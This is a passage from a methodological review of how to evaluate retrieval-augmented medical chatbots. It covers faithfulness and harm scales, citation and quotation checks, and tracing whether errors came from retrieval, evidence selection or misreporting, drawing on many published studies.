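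Another difficulty is that visible references can reveal which answer came from the retrieval system. To prevent this, Moureau, Davis and Hong (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, removed links and other identifying details. Six specialists in pelvic floor disorders scored the first five domains and chose the answer they preferred, then saw the sources and scored the sixth domain.

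The team compared standard ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, with a version that could search patient leaflets from the International Urogynecological Association. Across ten questions, the median QAMAI total was 16 without retrieval and 22 with it. Much of the gain remained after the team removed the sources domain, when the medians were 14.5 and 18. Median accuracy rose from 3 to 4, and the raters preferred the retrieval version in 81% of cases.

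The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast with the cancer study. Moureau and colleagues took their question topics directly from the leaflets in the knowledge base, so the search was very likely to find something relevant. The cancer team took its questions from patient queries and service information. The urogynaecologists also scored the standard model lower for accuracy than the nurses did, so retrieval had more to correct.

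Some of the domain results are fragile because Moureau and colleagues did not adjust for testing six domains. The P value for accuracy was 0.04, and a strict correction would require a value below about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6). The gain in the total score excluding the sources domain had a P value below 0.01 and doesn't depend on any one domain. It is reasonable evidence that good leaflets can improve answers to questions that the leaflets cover. However, QAMAI can't detect when an answer improves because its main advice comes from a leaflet but still contains statements that the leaflet doesn't support.

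### Scoring evidence attribution

Some researchers write their own scales for how well an answer is tied to evidence. In an early example, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024), Gilson, Ai and colleagues built a search system over about 70,000 ophthalmology documents and tested it with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Ten raters, six of them medical students, scored answers to 30 patient questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect) on accuracy, completeness and evidence attribution. The paper describes attribution as giving evidence that someone can verify and trace back to a statement.

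With retrieval, the average attribution score rose from 1.86 to 2.48, while accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23. The drop in completeness, from 3.47 to 3.27, was not significant. The team blames the losses on irrelevant retrieved documents. If the researchers had added the three scores, as QAMAI does with its six, the total would have risen from 8.85 to 8.98, hiding the loss of accuracy.

The size of that loss is doubtful, though. With retrieval, the paper's accuracy scores by topic are 3.41 for cataract, 3.39 for glaucoma and 3.35 for retina. An overall average can't be lower than all three of its parts, so at least one of these figures or the overall 3.23 must be wrong. A simple average of the topic scores gives a fall of about 0.14 instead of 0.29. Accuracy fell most clearly on cataract questions, from 3.91 to 3.41.

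The attribution scale also measures something other than faithfulness to the retrieved passages, because raters apply it to the references that the answer lists. Only 173 of the 277 references in the retrieval version's answers came from the ten documents retrieved for each question. The version without retrieval received an attribution score too, although it had no retrieved passages. A rater has to open the listed references to use such a scale properly, but doesn't need to see what the model was given.

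### Different meanings of "faithfulness"

A scale labelled "faithfulness" may not involve comparing the answer with the retrieved passages either. For example, a man with high blood pressure might ask a chatbot what he can do besides taking his tablets. The only retrieved passage recommends a 30-minute walk on most days. The chatbot recommends the walk and also tells him to eat less salt. The advice about salt is medically sound, but it isn't in the passage.

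Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots*, used two measures that would score this answer differently. "Faithfulness" is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports, so the answer would get 50%. They considered this insufficient because it doesn't show whether an answer follows medical guidelines or agrees with clinicians, so they added "medical faithfulness", a 1-to-5 rating of medical accuracy, safety and agreement with physicians' answers. If the physicians' answer also recommended less salt, the chatbot's answer could get full marks.

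Two physicians applied the second measure's criteria to 189 answers from three small open models, Gemma 3 (1B), Llama 3.2 (1B) and Qwen 3 (0.6B). Some answers came from models given no documents, only an instruction to play a role such as a hypertension expert. Gemma 3 averaged 4.10 with only the role instruction and 4.33 with retrieval, a difference that was not significant. A model can therefore score highly on medical faithfulness without being given any passages.

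A claim can also be faithful to the passage but medically unfaithful, as would happen if this chatbot repeated a wrong answer that GPT-4 had generated for its knowledge base. The knowledge base contained 1,473 question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 315 were original records and GPT-4 generated the rest. The team checked a random sample of 100 and found no significant problems, but clinicians did not systematically validate the others.

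*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* gives two definitions of faithfulness. In the methods section, a faithful answer contains only information that the reference answer supports, while the model judge's prompt also allows established medical knowledge. The judge receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, but not the patient notes the model used.

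On that paper's correctness scale, if the reference answer is that a patient went to hospital and the model writes that the patient went on Tuesday, the model's answer gets full marks because the added day contradicts nothing. That may be reasonable for scoring correctness, but a faithfulness check should count the day as unsupported unless it appears in the notes.

Because they compared answers with experts' answers, Prabha and colleagues could report faithfulness even for versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash that retrieved nothing. In an earlier Mayo Clinic study, *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (2025), three physicians rated the completeness and consistency of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers against reference answers. The study's faithfulness score of 0.956 came from software that compared the answers with passages, not from the physicians.

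### What a faithfulness scale needs

#### Passages in view

To rate faithfulness, reviewers need to see the passages the model received and be told to compare the answer with them. Without the passages, even a question about invented content measures what reviewers believe to be false or invented, rather than faithfulness. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), for example, five physicians marked whether chatbot answers to 30 posts from a Reddit medical forum contained hallucinated facts, but the models had received only the posts, so there were no source passages to compare the answers with.

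Those physicians did see the original post beside each answer, which reviewers also need. When a system uses the patient's record, they need that too. In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, three clinicians graded 85 exchanges between patients and a chatbot, each with a summary of the patient's health record. A summary is enough to judge whether advice suits the patient, but to check a specific test result or date, reviewers would need the part of the record that the model used.

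#### Anchored score points

An anchor is a description of what an answer must look like to earn a particular score. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) illustrates the problem with using only general labels. Two clinicians rated ten answers on a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". For relevance and conciseness, one gave an average of 4.20 and the other 3.30. The second clinician may have found more unnecessary text or had a stricter idea of "Good", but we can't tell which from the scores.

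The three physicians in the 2025 Mayo Clinic study also agreed poorly on consistency and relevance, and the paper gives the lack of standardized rubrics as one reason. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, had written definitions, but its raters still needed clarification during the review about how to apply "guideline adherence" and "actionability" to questions that mainly asked for an explanation.

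Anchors can also combine qualities that should be scored separately. On the scale that Aguzzi and colleagues used for medical faithfulness, a 2 means the answer is on topic but clinically unsafe, and a 3 means it is mostly correct with minor inaccuracies. A 4 means it is correct and safe but slightly wordy, and a 5 means it is also concise. Averaging the scores gives the step from 2 to 3, which may affect a patient's survival, the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, which is a matter of style.

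The faithfulness prompt in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* leaves a gap between scores of 3 and 4. An answer gets a 3 when about half its claims have support and a 4 when nearly all do, with only minimal, harmless additions. An answer with support for three quarters of its claims fits neither score. By asking whether additions are harmless, the prompt also mixes a judgement about risk into a scale that should measure support.

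A panel that wants one score per answer could base its anchors on the verdicts used for individual claims:

| Score | What the reviewer finds in the retrieved passages |
|---|---|
| 5 | Full support for every claim |
| 4 | At least partial support for every claim |
| 3 | No support for at least one claim, but full support for more than half |
| 2 | No support for at least one claim, and full support for half or fewer |
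| 1 | A contradiction of at least one claim |

The reviewer gives a 1 if the answer contains any contradiction, and otherwise the highest score whose description fits. The wound-care answer has full support for two of its four claims and none for the advice about baths, so it gets a 2. If the model had also put the fever threshold at 39°C instead of 38°C, the score would drop to 1. Replacing the fever advice with unsupported advice about loose clothing would leave the score at 2. The scale therefore distinguishes this contradiction from this unsupported claim, which lower the strict and lenient rates by the same amount.

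This scale is only an illustration, and a panel might reasonably treat a trivial contradiction more leniently. Like any verdict on a whole answer, it also penalizes long answers. Reviewers should also copy out the sentence that lowered the score so that the developer knows what to fix. Reviewers who do all this have done much of the work of a claim-by-claim check. An overall impression of the answer is quicker to form but harder to interpret.

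Raters need practice with any scale, and the procedure AHRQ recommends for PEMAT would work here. All raters independently score the same two documents, identify the items on which they often differ, and explain their reasons. They then decide together how to apply the instructions and repeat the exercise with new documents until they agree on most items.

#### A separate grade for harm

An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be dangerous, and some unsupported statements are harmless. In the wound-care answer, the unsupported advice about baths is probably just a nuisance, while the missing instruction about a leaking wound is much more serious. If one score combined support and harm, readers couldn't tell from it which kind of problem an answer has.

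The diabetes counselling study used a safety flag alongside its quality scales. Raters chose 0 for no concern, 1 for a minor concern that needs correction before clinical use, and 2 for advice that is unsafe or clearly contraindicated. A panel can add the flag to almost any review with little extra work, although a score of 1 will cover many different problems.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) grades severity and likelihood separately. On the severity scale, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely if the user follows the answer, 3 means the answer could cause limited or reversible harm, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale rates how likely the user is to act on the harmful content. Its lowest score is for a direct, urgent and authoritative instruction with no alternatives, which the rubric treats as having a more than 80%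 chance of being followed. This distinguishes a dangerous suggestion surrounded by warnings from the same suggestion given as an order. Because 5 is the safest score on the "severity" scale, anyone publishing such results should state clearly which way the scale runs.

The same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) counts an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient when the patient or a caregiver acts on it. One of its examples is advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby. A reviewer who saw only the answer and a general passage about fluids might miss the danger.

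Defining harm by what happens when someone follows an answer's advice can miss the harm from advice the answer omits. The prostate cancer study's safety grade covered missing guidance about urgent care, as well as misleading information and inappropriate reassurance. On the study's three-point scales, the chatbot averaged 2.9 for correctness and 2.7 for safety. Raters are more likely to notice an omission if they have a list of what the answer should contain. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) drew up such lists for 100 clinical cases, and specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, with three ratings for each. The rating scale combines the appropriateness of an action with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity, and covers both taking an inappropriate action and omitting an appropriate one.

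Few hospitals could list the essential warnings for every question a patient might ask, but a panel could list them for the most common topics. The panel should report how many answers received the worst harm grade, as well as any average. If 99 answers score 5 and one scores 1, the worst grade, because it could kill someone, the average is still 4.96.

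## Checking citations and quotations

Patients seldom see the retrieved passages. They see a link, a footnote number or a short quotation beside a sentence, and this citation may not support the sentence even if a retrieved passage does. Suppose the wound-care chatbot writes "Shower after 48 hours, and call the ward if your temperature exceeds 38°C", then quotes only "Shower after 48 hours". The claim is faithful to the leaflet, but the quotation supports only the advice about showering. A patient would have to open the leaflet to confirm the advice about fever, which matters more.

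A claim can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still fail a citation check. Checking the claim against all the retrieved passages as well helps the developer choose a repair. If no passage supports the claim, the model has added something. If a passage supports it but the citation misses that passage, the advice can stay, and the developer needs to fix how the model chooses which passages to cite.

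### Four checks on each citation

A reviewer can go through these questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. Does the claim have a citation?
2. Does the link open the source it names?
3. If there is a quotation, does it appear word for word in that source?
4. Does the cited text back every part of the claim?

Software can do most of the work for the first three. The last needs judgement.

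#### Finding a citation

Many chatbot answers can't be checked against their sources because they don't indicate any. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* examined 100 answers that public chatbots gave on their default settings. Only 37 gave some indication of where the information came from, and only 13 gave any indication of how current it was.

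It may be unclear which claims a citation covers. Zhang and colleagues assigned each citation to the nearest claim before it. Under this rule, only 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation, because the model tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Counting each citation for the five claims before it would raise the figure to 86.3%. The stricter rule suits patients better, since a reader who sees five links after a paragraph has to work out which sentence each one belongs to. Either way, reviewers should report their rule along with the result.

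#### Opening the source

In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a curvature of the penis due to scar tissue), two reviewers recorded separately whether each source was genuine and whether it contained the information. In one of the four possible outcomes, a link leads to a different page from the one named, but that page still contains the information.

Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* describes a Columbia Journalism Review test in which more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited made-up or broken links. The test was about news articles. A reader who clicks on a dead link at least learns that something is wrong.

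A working link to the wrong paper is harder to notice. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues gave models 36 clinical scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases, with no documents to read, and told them to cite an entry in PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different PubMed numbers. Only 34 (5.9%) did not exist, so a check that only opened each link would have passed 94% of them. But 455 (78.9%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The other 88 were counted as relevant only because they were about neuromuscular disease, so even those might not have supported the claims beside them.

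A RAG system can largely avoid this problem by storing identifiers with its passages, as the midwives' assistant in Zanzibar does. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 guideline and journal text without identifiers, it produced no traceable citations.

#### Matching the quotation

Software can search the source for the quoted words, but someone has to decide how exact the match must be. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, dashes and spacing, and allowed an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appeared in the source in the same order. By this standard, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69.0% of the 783 from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

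The ellipsis rule is risky in medicine. If a leaflet reads "You can take ibuprofen for the pain unless you have kidney disease. Take it with food", the quotation "You can take ibuprofen for the pain … Take it with food" would pass, even though it omits the exception, which could matter most. In the study, the model that used ellipses most had them in only 7.3% of its quotations, so a patient-facing tool could forbid them.

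A quotation is usually wrong when software can't find a close match for it. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps scriptwriters use research on climate change. Its model, GPT-OSS-120b, produced 1,340 quotations, and software flagged 84 as partial or weak matches. The team read all 84 and found 79 incorrect: 37 fabrications, 36 misattributions and 6 paraphrases. They did not review the other 1,256, so it is unknown how many bad quotations the software missed.

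#### Comparing the quotation with the claim

For the last check, the reviewer gives the same verdicts of full, partial or no support as in a faithfulness check, but uses only the cited text. A claim is not supported just because the cited text doesn't contradict it. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that here come with their sources. Their paper's summary reports 99% "claim-support agreement" in an audit of 200 claims. Few readers would guess that this figure counts every claim that the abstract of the cited paper did not contradict. The abstracts directly supported only 53% of the claims, and most of the other abstracts were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. The judge, GPT-4.1, read only abstracts, so the full papers may support more.

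### How often cited sources fall short

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check four commercial search tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They used two rates that are still useful:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements = 51.5%

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations = 74.5%

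Recall falls when statements lack evidence, and precision falls when a tool attaches irrelevant links. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less precise citations. According to the paper, this is because tools that copied or closely paraphrased web pages cited them accurately but gave less useful answers. This is a problem for patient information, which usually has to reword its source.

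The main medical baseline is SourceCheckup, which splits a model's answer into statements and checks each one against the sources cited for it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied it to seven models, 800 common medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and the sources sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

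These last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If every response contained five statements, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 83% of responses would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual share was much lower, so some of GPT-4o's responses probably had several unsupported statements while many had none. A hospital that checks only a few responses could easily miss the ones with unsupported statements.

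Because software gave the verdicts, the results depend on whether doctors agree with it. Everything PR News, a trade site, reports that three US doctors independently rated 400 of the pairs in the published study. Wu and colleagues write that doctors' assessments further validated the results. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* covers an earlier version of the study, with five models and 1,200 questions. There, the software agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than a single colleague because it reduces the effect of individual doctors' lapses.

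GPT-4o is now several generations old, but later systems still have this problem. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used general rather than medical questions to audit search tools and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

### From a genuine quotation to full support

The more recent study by Zhang and colleagues separates the stages at which a citation can fail. Their prompt told each model to answer from the supplied guideline sections in two or three short sentences and to follow every claim with a short quotation. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage in the first round. For the last column, a model judge searched each model's supplied guideline sections for details missing from its quotations.

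| Model | Has a citation | Has a word-for-word quotation | Quotation gives at least partial support | Quotation gives full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

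Claude Opus 5 almost always attached a genuine quotation on the right subject, but the quotation usually did not cover the whole claim. The quotations fully supported 244 of its 658 claims. For another 316, nearly half, the search found the missing details in text the model had read but not quoted, bringing the total supported to 560, or 85.1%.

GPT-5.4 leads by 38.5 percentage points on quotations but by only 7.6 after the search. Most of the difference therefore comes from how well the two models choose their evidence, and much less from how often they add information. The weaker choice of evidence might not matter much to a hospital that plans to have clinicians review every answer against the full guideline, but for a patient who sees only the quotation, the 38.5-point gap is the relevant one.

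The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%. Two members of the team labelled 70 claims without seeing the verdicts of the model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had marked as fully supported. Of the 30 it had marked as partly supported, one member rated four as fully supported and the other rated five, so the judge may be slightly strict. They did not test the search in this way. Software confirmed that the words the search returned were in the guidelines, but only the model judged whether those words completed the support.

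Part of the shortfall also came from the prompt, which asked for a short quotation. When the team changed only that instruction, asking for a passage that supported every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. Quotations became about 27% longer on average across the models. The change is easy to make and worth trying first, but it left Claude Opus 5 with incomplete evidence for almost half its claims.

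GPT-4o mini, not patients, wrote the questions from 74 guideline subsections, with instructions to imitate nurses and other members of a care team. For each subsection, it wrote one question that looked up a recommendation, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. A typical question of the last kind was how a clinician can explain why blood pressure categories matter. Patients ask vaguer questions, sometimes with mistaken premises, and need answers in simpler words than the guideline uses. Every question could be answered from the guidelines, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is close to the best case for the models. For both reasons, a patient chatbot could well score lower.

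### Four types of shortfall

Zhang and colleagues also classified how claims went beyond their quotations. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column gives each type's share of the 3,145 shortfalls across all fourteen models:

| Type | Quotation | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "Take the tablets with food." | Take the tablets with food, twice a day. | 87% |
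| Inflated strength | "You may consider wearing a support belt." | You must wear a support belt. | 9% |
| Inflated scope | "People with diabetes should check their feet daily." | Everyone should check their feet daily. | 4% |
| Association turned into cause | "People who walk daily have fewer blood clots." | Walking daily prevents blood clots. | 0.4% |

To tell an addition from an overstatement, the reviewer checks whether the quotation makes the claim's point at all. If it does, but the claim states the point more strongly or more widely, the claim is an overstatement. If it doesn't, the claim is an addition, however forcefully it is worded. So "People with kidney disease should check their feet daily" would be an addition, because the quotation is about people with diabetes and doesn't mention kidney disease. It would count as inflated scope only if the claim had loosened or dropped the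 restriction to people with diabetes.

Details that go beyond the quotation often look harmless. GLM-5.2 wrote that high-intensity statins, which lower cholesterol, are preferred for patients at high risk of heart disease. It named atorvastatin at 40–80 mg and rosuvastatin at 20–40 mg, with an expected fall in LDL cholesterol of at least 50%. Its quotation supported the preference and the two drugs but didn't include the doses or the 50% figure. A clinician may already know these figures, but a patient can't use the quotation to check the dose on a prescription.

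Additions and overstatements also need different remedies. A longer or second quotation fixes an addition if the source contains the missing detail. Fixing an overstatement requires changing the claim, because the quotation already contains the weaker version. After the search, 98 of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support. Of these, 54 were overstatements, 31 were additions and 13 had no valid quotation.

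Overstatement is probably more common in patient-facing text than the shares in the table indicate, because simplification often removes qualifying words. The four types are harder to assign than the basic verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 40 cases of inflated strength among Claude Opus 5's claims, while GPT-5 mini found 22 and Grok 4.3 found 20. The human check covered only the degree of support, so there is no evidence about which count is most accurate. A clinician panel that uses the four types should first agree on some worked examples.

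### Citations and readers' trust

The experiments suggest that most people don't check citations carefully, and that citations make an answer more convincing anyway. Careful checking by patients would limit the damage from poor citations.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with no links, one link or five links, and some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random links raised trust, although valid ones raised it more, and five links did no better than one. Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). The study counted holding the mouse over a link to see its address as checking, so participants read a source for at most 9.8% of these answers, and probably fewer.

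Checking the links seems to have helped. When participants checked random links, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, which did not differ significantly from the 7.73 for answers without links. But participants may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted, so this comparison can't establish that checking lowered their trust.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid, broken or made up. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, which is worrying for health information because they may also find the sources harder to read.

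That result is an average over nine questions, mostly about public policy. References had no significant effect on the two health questions, which concerned universal healthcare and how often adults need vaccines. Only the vaccine question resembles something a patient would ask. Results for single questions are less precise than the average, so these two don't show that references have no effect on health answers. Still, the overall result shouldn't be quoted as if it came from patients.

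Both experiments used crude faults. A reader can recognize a dead link or a link to an unrelated subject at a glance. The typical fault in the study by Zhang and colleagues was a genuine quotation from the right guideline that supported most, but not all, of a claim. This kind of fault is much harder to spot, and neither experiment tested it.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity, partly on questions from their own fields. All 21 complained that the tools misattributed or misinterpreted sources. The participants had 90 minutes, a researcher asking them to think aloud, and usually enough knowledge to recognize a mistake, whereas few patients have any of these.

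Good citations may also justifiably increase clinicians' trust. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of the source text beside its answer. UroBot's model is GPT-4o with retrieval, according to the systematic review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*. Thirty urologists worked through ten cancer cases and preferred UroBot for trust. They rated its sources as verifiable 84% of the time, against 35% for ChatGPT. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from that of better advice.

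Designers have tried to encourage checking by marking doubtful quotations. The scriptwriting tool that Xu and colleagues tested underlined quotations in green if they closely matched the source, yellow if they partly matched and red if they matched weakly. With the colours on, 26 professionals hovered over citations an average of about 21 times each, up from about 3, and hovered more often over poorly matched quotations than over green ones. They did not open significantly more sources. Their trust in the tool rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale.

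In a health chatbot, that extra trust could be misplaced, because a green underline shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations would be underlined in green, even though 61% of its claims had a genuine quotation that did not fully support them. Developers who use such colours for patients should base them on the support verdict, or at least label the green quotations "these words appear in the leaflet".

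## Finding which stage an error came from

When a chatbot gives a patient the wrong fever threshold, the error could have come from any of three stages. The search may have missed the right passage. The search may have found it, but the model didn't use it. Or the model may have used the passage but misreported it. Each failure needs a different fix. For example, telling the model to follow its sources more strictly won't help if the search didn't retrieve the ward leaflet that gives the correct threshold.

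Most published evaluations can't distinguish these failures. Of the 157 health-care RAG studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 47 (30%) evaluated retrieval separately, and 41 (26%) evaluated faithfulness.

### Tracing one error

The reviewer needs the saved passages and a short list of the statements that a good answer must contain. A clinician should write this list before seeing the chatbot's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it. For each missing or wrong statement, the reviewer then looks for the correct version in the retrieved passages. Here is how that works for the wound-care leaflet, which tells patients to call the ward if their temperature exceeds 38°C:

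| What went wrong | Retrieved passages | Answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the passage | Only the advice on showering | Call if your temperature goes above 39°C | Add the missing document or improve the search |
| The model did not use the passage | The 38°C instruction | No mention of fever | Remove competing passages, or tell the model to include every warning |
| The model misreported the passage | The 38°C instruction | Call if your temperature stays above 38°C for two days | Require exact numbers and conditions, or try a stronger model |

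*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* contains examples of unused and misreported evidence from tests in which Llama 4 answered patients' questions about their hospital stay. One clinical note included instructions for tapering dexamethasone (a steroid), but the answer said there was no specific order for taking the medicines. In another case, the model correctly reported that a patient had received antibiotics for pneumonia, but attributed the decision to a chest X-ray showing low oxygen levels. The note did not support that explanation, and an X-ray can't show oxygen levels.

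If the passages lack the statement, the reviewer should search the whole knowledge base by hand. If no document contains it, the developer has to add one; otherwise, the search failed to retrieve it. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), which describes a repair system for general question answering, also distinguishes a badly written query from a failure of the search tool.

A reviewer can't always tell from the text alone whether the model used a passage. If the passage gives a threshold of 38°C and the answer gives 39°C, the model may have misreported the passage or relied on its training. The reviewer can change the number in the passage to 37°C and run the question several more times. If the threshold in the answer changes too, the model is using the passage and getting it wrong. If it stays at 39°C, the number probably comes from training.

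Another experiment is to give the model only the correct passage. If the answer is now right, the error came from the search or from the other passages it returned. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) includes such a comparison on rare clinical questions that guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2, given five reports from an ordinary search, scored higher than specialized medical models given the correct report. So good retrieval can't fully make up for a model that uses evidence poorly.

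An answer can also fail at several stages at once, which is a reason to diagnose each statement separately. Researchers who give each wrong answer a single label have to decide which cause to check first. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed answers to questions about tumours with a particular genetic feature. They checked for a misread question, then a retrieval failure, then ignored context, then faulty reasoning, and recorded the first that applied. This fixed order makes the labels consistent, but an answer counts as a retrieval failure even if the model would also have mishandled the right passage.

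### What medical experts found at each stage

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, November 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on these stages. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Patients had asked 100 of the questions on an online consultation platform, and the other 100 were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements in total. Nine medical students and graduates judged the passages and citations, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers.

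The knowledge base combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a library of educational articles. MedCPT, a search model trained on PubMed search logs, retrieved 16 passages for each question.

The annotators compared everything with a list of "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer needs. For patient questions, the list came from physicians' answers, in which human annotators had already marked the essential statements. For exam questions, GPT-4o extracted the statements from expert explanations and chose the essential ones.

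#### Retrieval

A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partially supported at least one must-have statement. The team calculated three rates for the 16 passages:

precision = relevant passages ÷ all retrieved passages

miss rate = questions with no relevant passage ÷ all questions

coverage = must-have statements with support in the passages ÷ all must-have statements

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All questions |
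|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The search did better on patient questions than on exam questions, probably because exam questions give the main problem within a long case history. But it still found nothing relevant for a quarter of the patient questions. Precision was also scored leniently, since a passage could count as partial support even if the reader needed outside knowledge to complete the inference.

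At that level of coverage, a chatbot that stated only what these passages supported would have had to leave out about 60% of the essential content in its answers to patients. Stricter instructions to stay within the passages would therefore make a chatbot's answers more faithful but less useful until someone fixed the search.

#### Selection

The annotators next matched the references in each answer with the retrieved passages. This gave two more rates:

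selection precision = relevant passages cited ÷ all retrieved passages cited

selection recall = relevant passages cited ÷ all relevant passages retrieved

GPT-4o had a precision of 41% and a recall of 49%, while Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%. Citing passages at random would have given a precision of about 22%, so both models did better than chance but still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

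Some of those bad citations came from retrieval failures. The search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions, so any retrieved passage the model cited for them counted as irrelevant. A team repeating this analysis should calculate selection precision only for questions with at least one relevant passage. Recall can also mislead, because several passages may support the same statement and an answer needs only one.

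#### The finished answers

With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than 2 points for both models. GPT-4o's 6-point fall is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, so some of it may be due to chance. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which statements were correct. On patient questions alone, GPT-4o's factual correctness fell by about 2%, according to the paper.

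Retrieval did not make the answers more complete either. The share of must-have statements that the answers included fell by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also reports that GPT-4o's completeness fell by 8% for patient questions and 3% for exam questions, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. The next table groups the must-have statements by what happened to the evidence for them, and shows the percentage each model included without and with retrieval.

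| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supported it and the model cited the passage | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| A passage supported it but the model did not cite the passage | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| No passage supported it | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

Retrieval helped only when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. The gains in the top row may be partly circular, since a model that cites evidence for a statement has usually made the statement. The drop in the last row is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B included about half of these statements without any passages, and fewer when it received passages that didn't support them.

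Some errors are easy to trace. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of that name, and Llama-3.1-8B described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models answered correctly without retrieval, but with it they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the passages were about trends across the population. A faithfulness check could pass both answers, because they may well match their passages. Finding the problem requires comparing the passages with the question.

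A different kind of error occurred with a question about the safest amount of Advil (a brand of ibuprofen) to take at one time. Several retrieved studies used 400 mg as a standard single adult dose, but GPT-4o told the patient that this was the safest dose. This misreported the studies, since a dose can be standard in research without being the safest.

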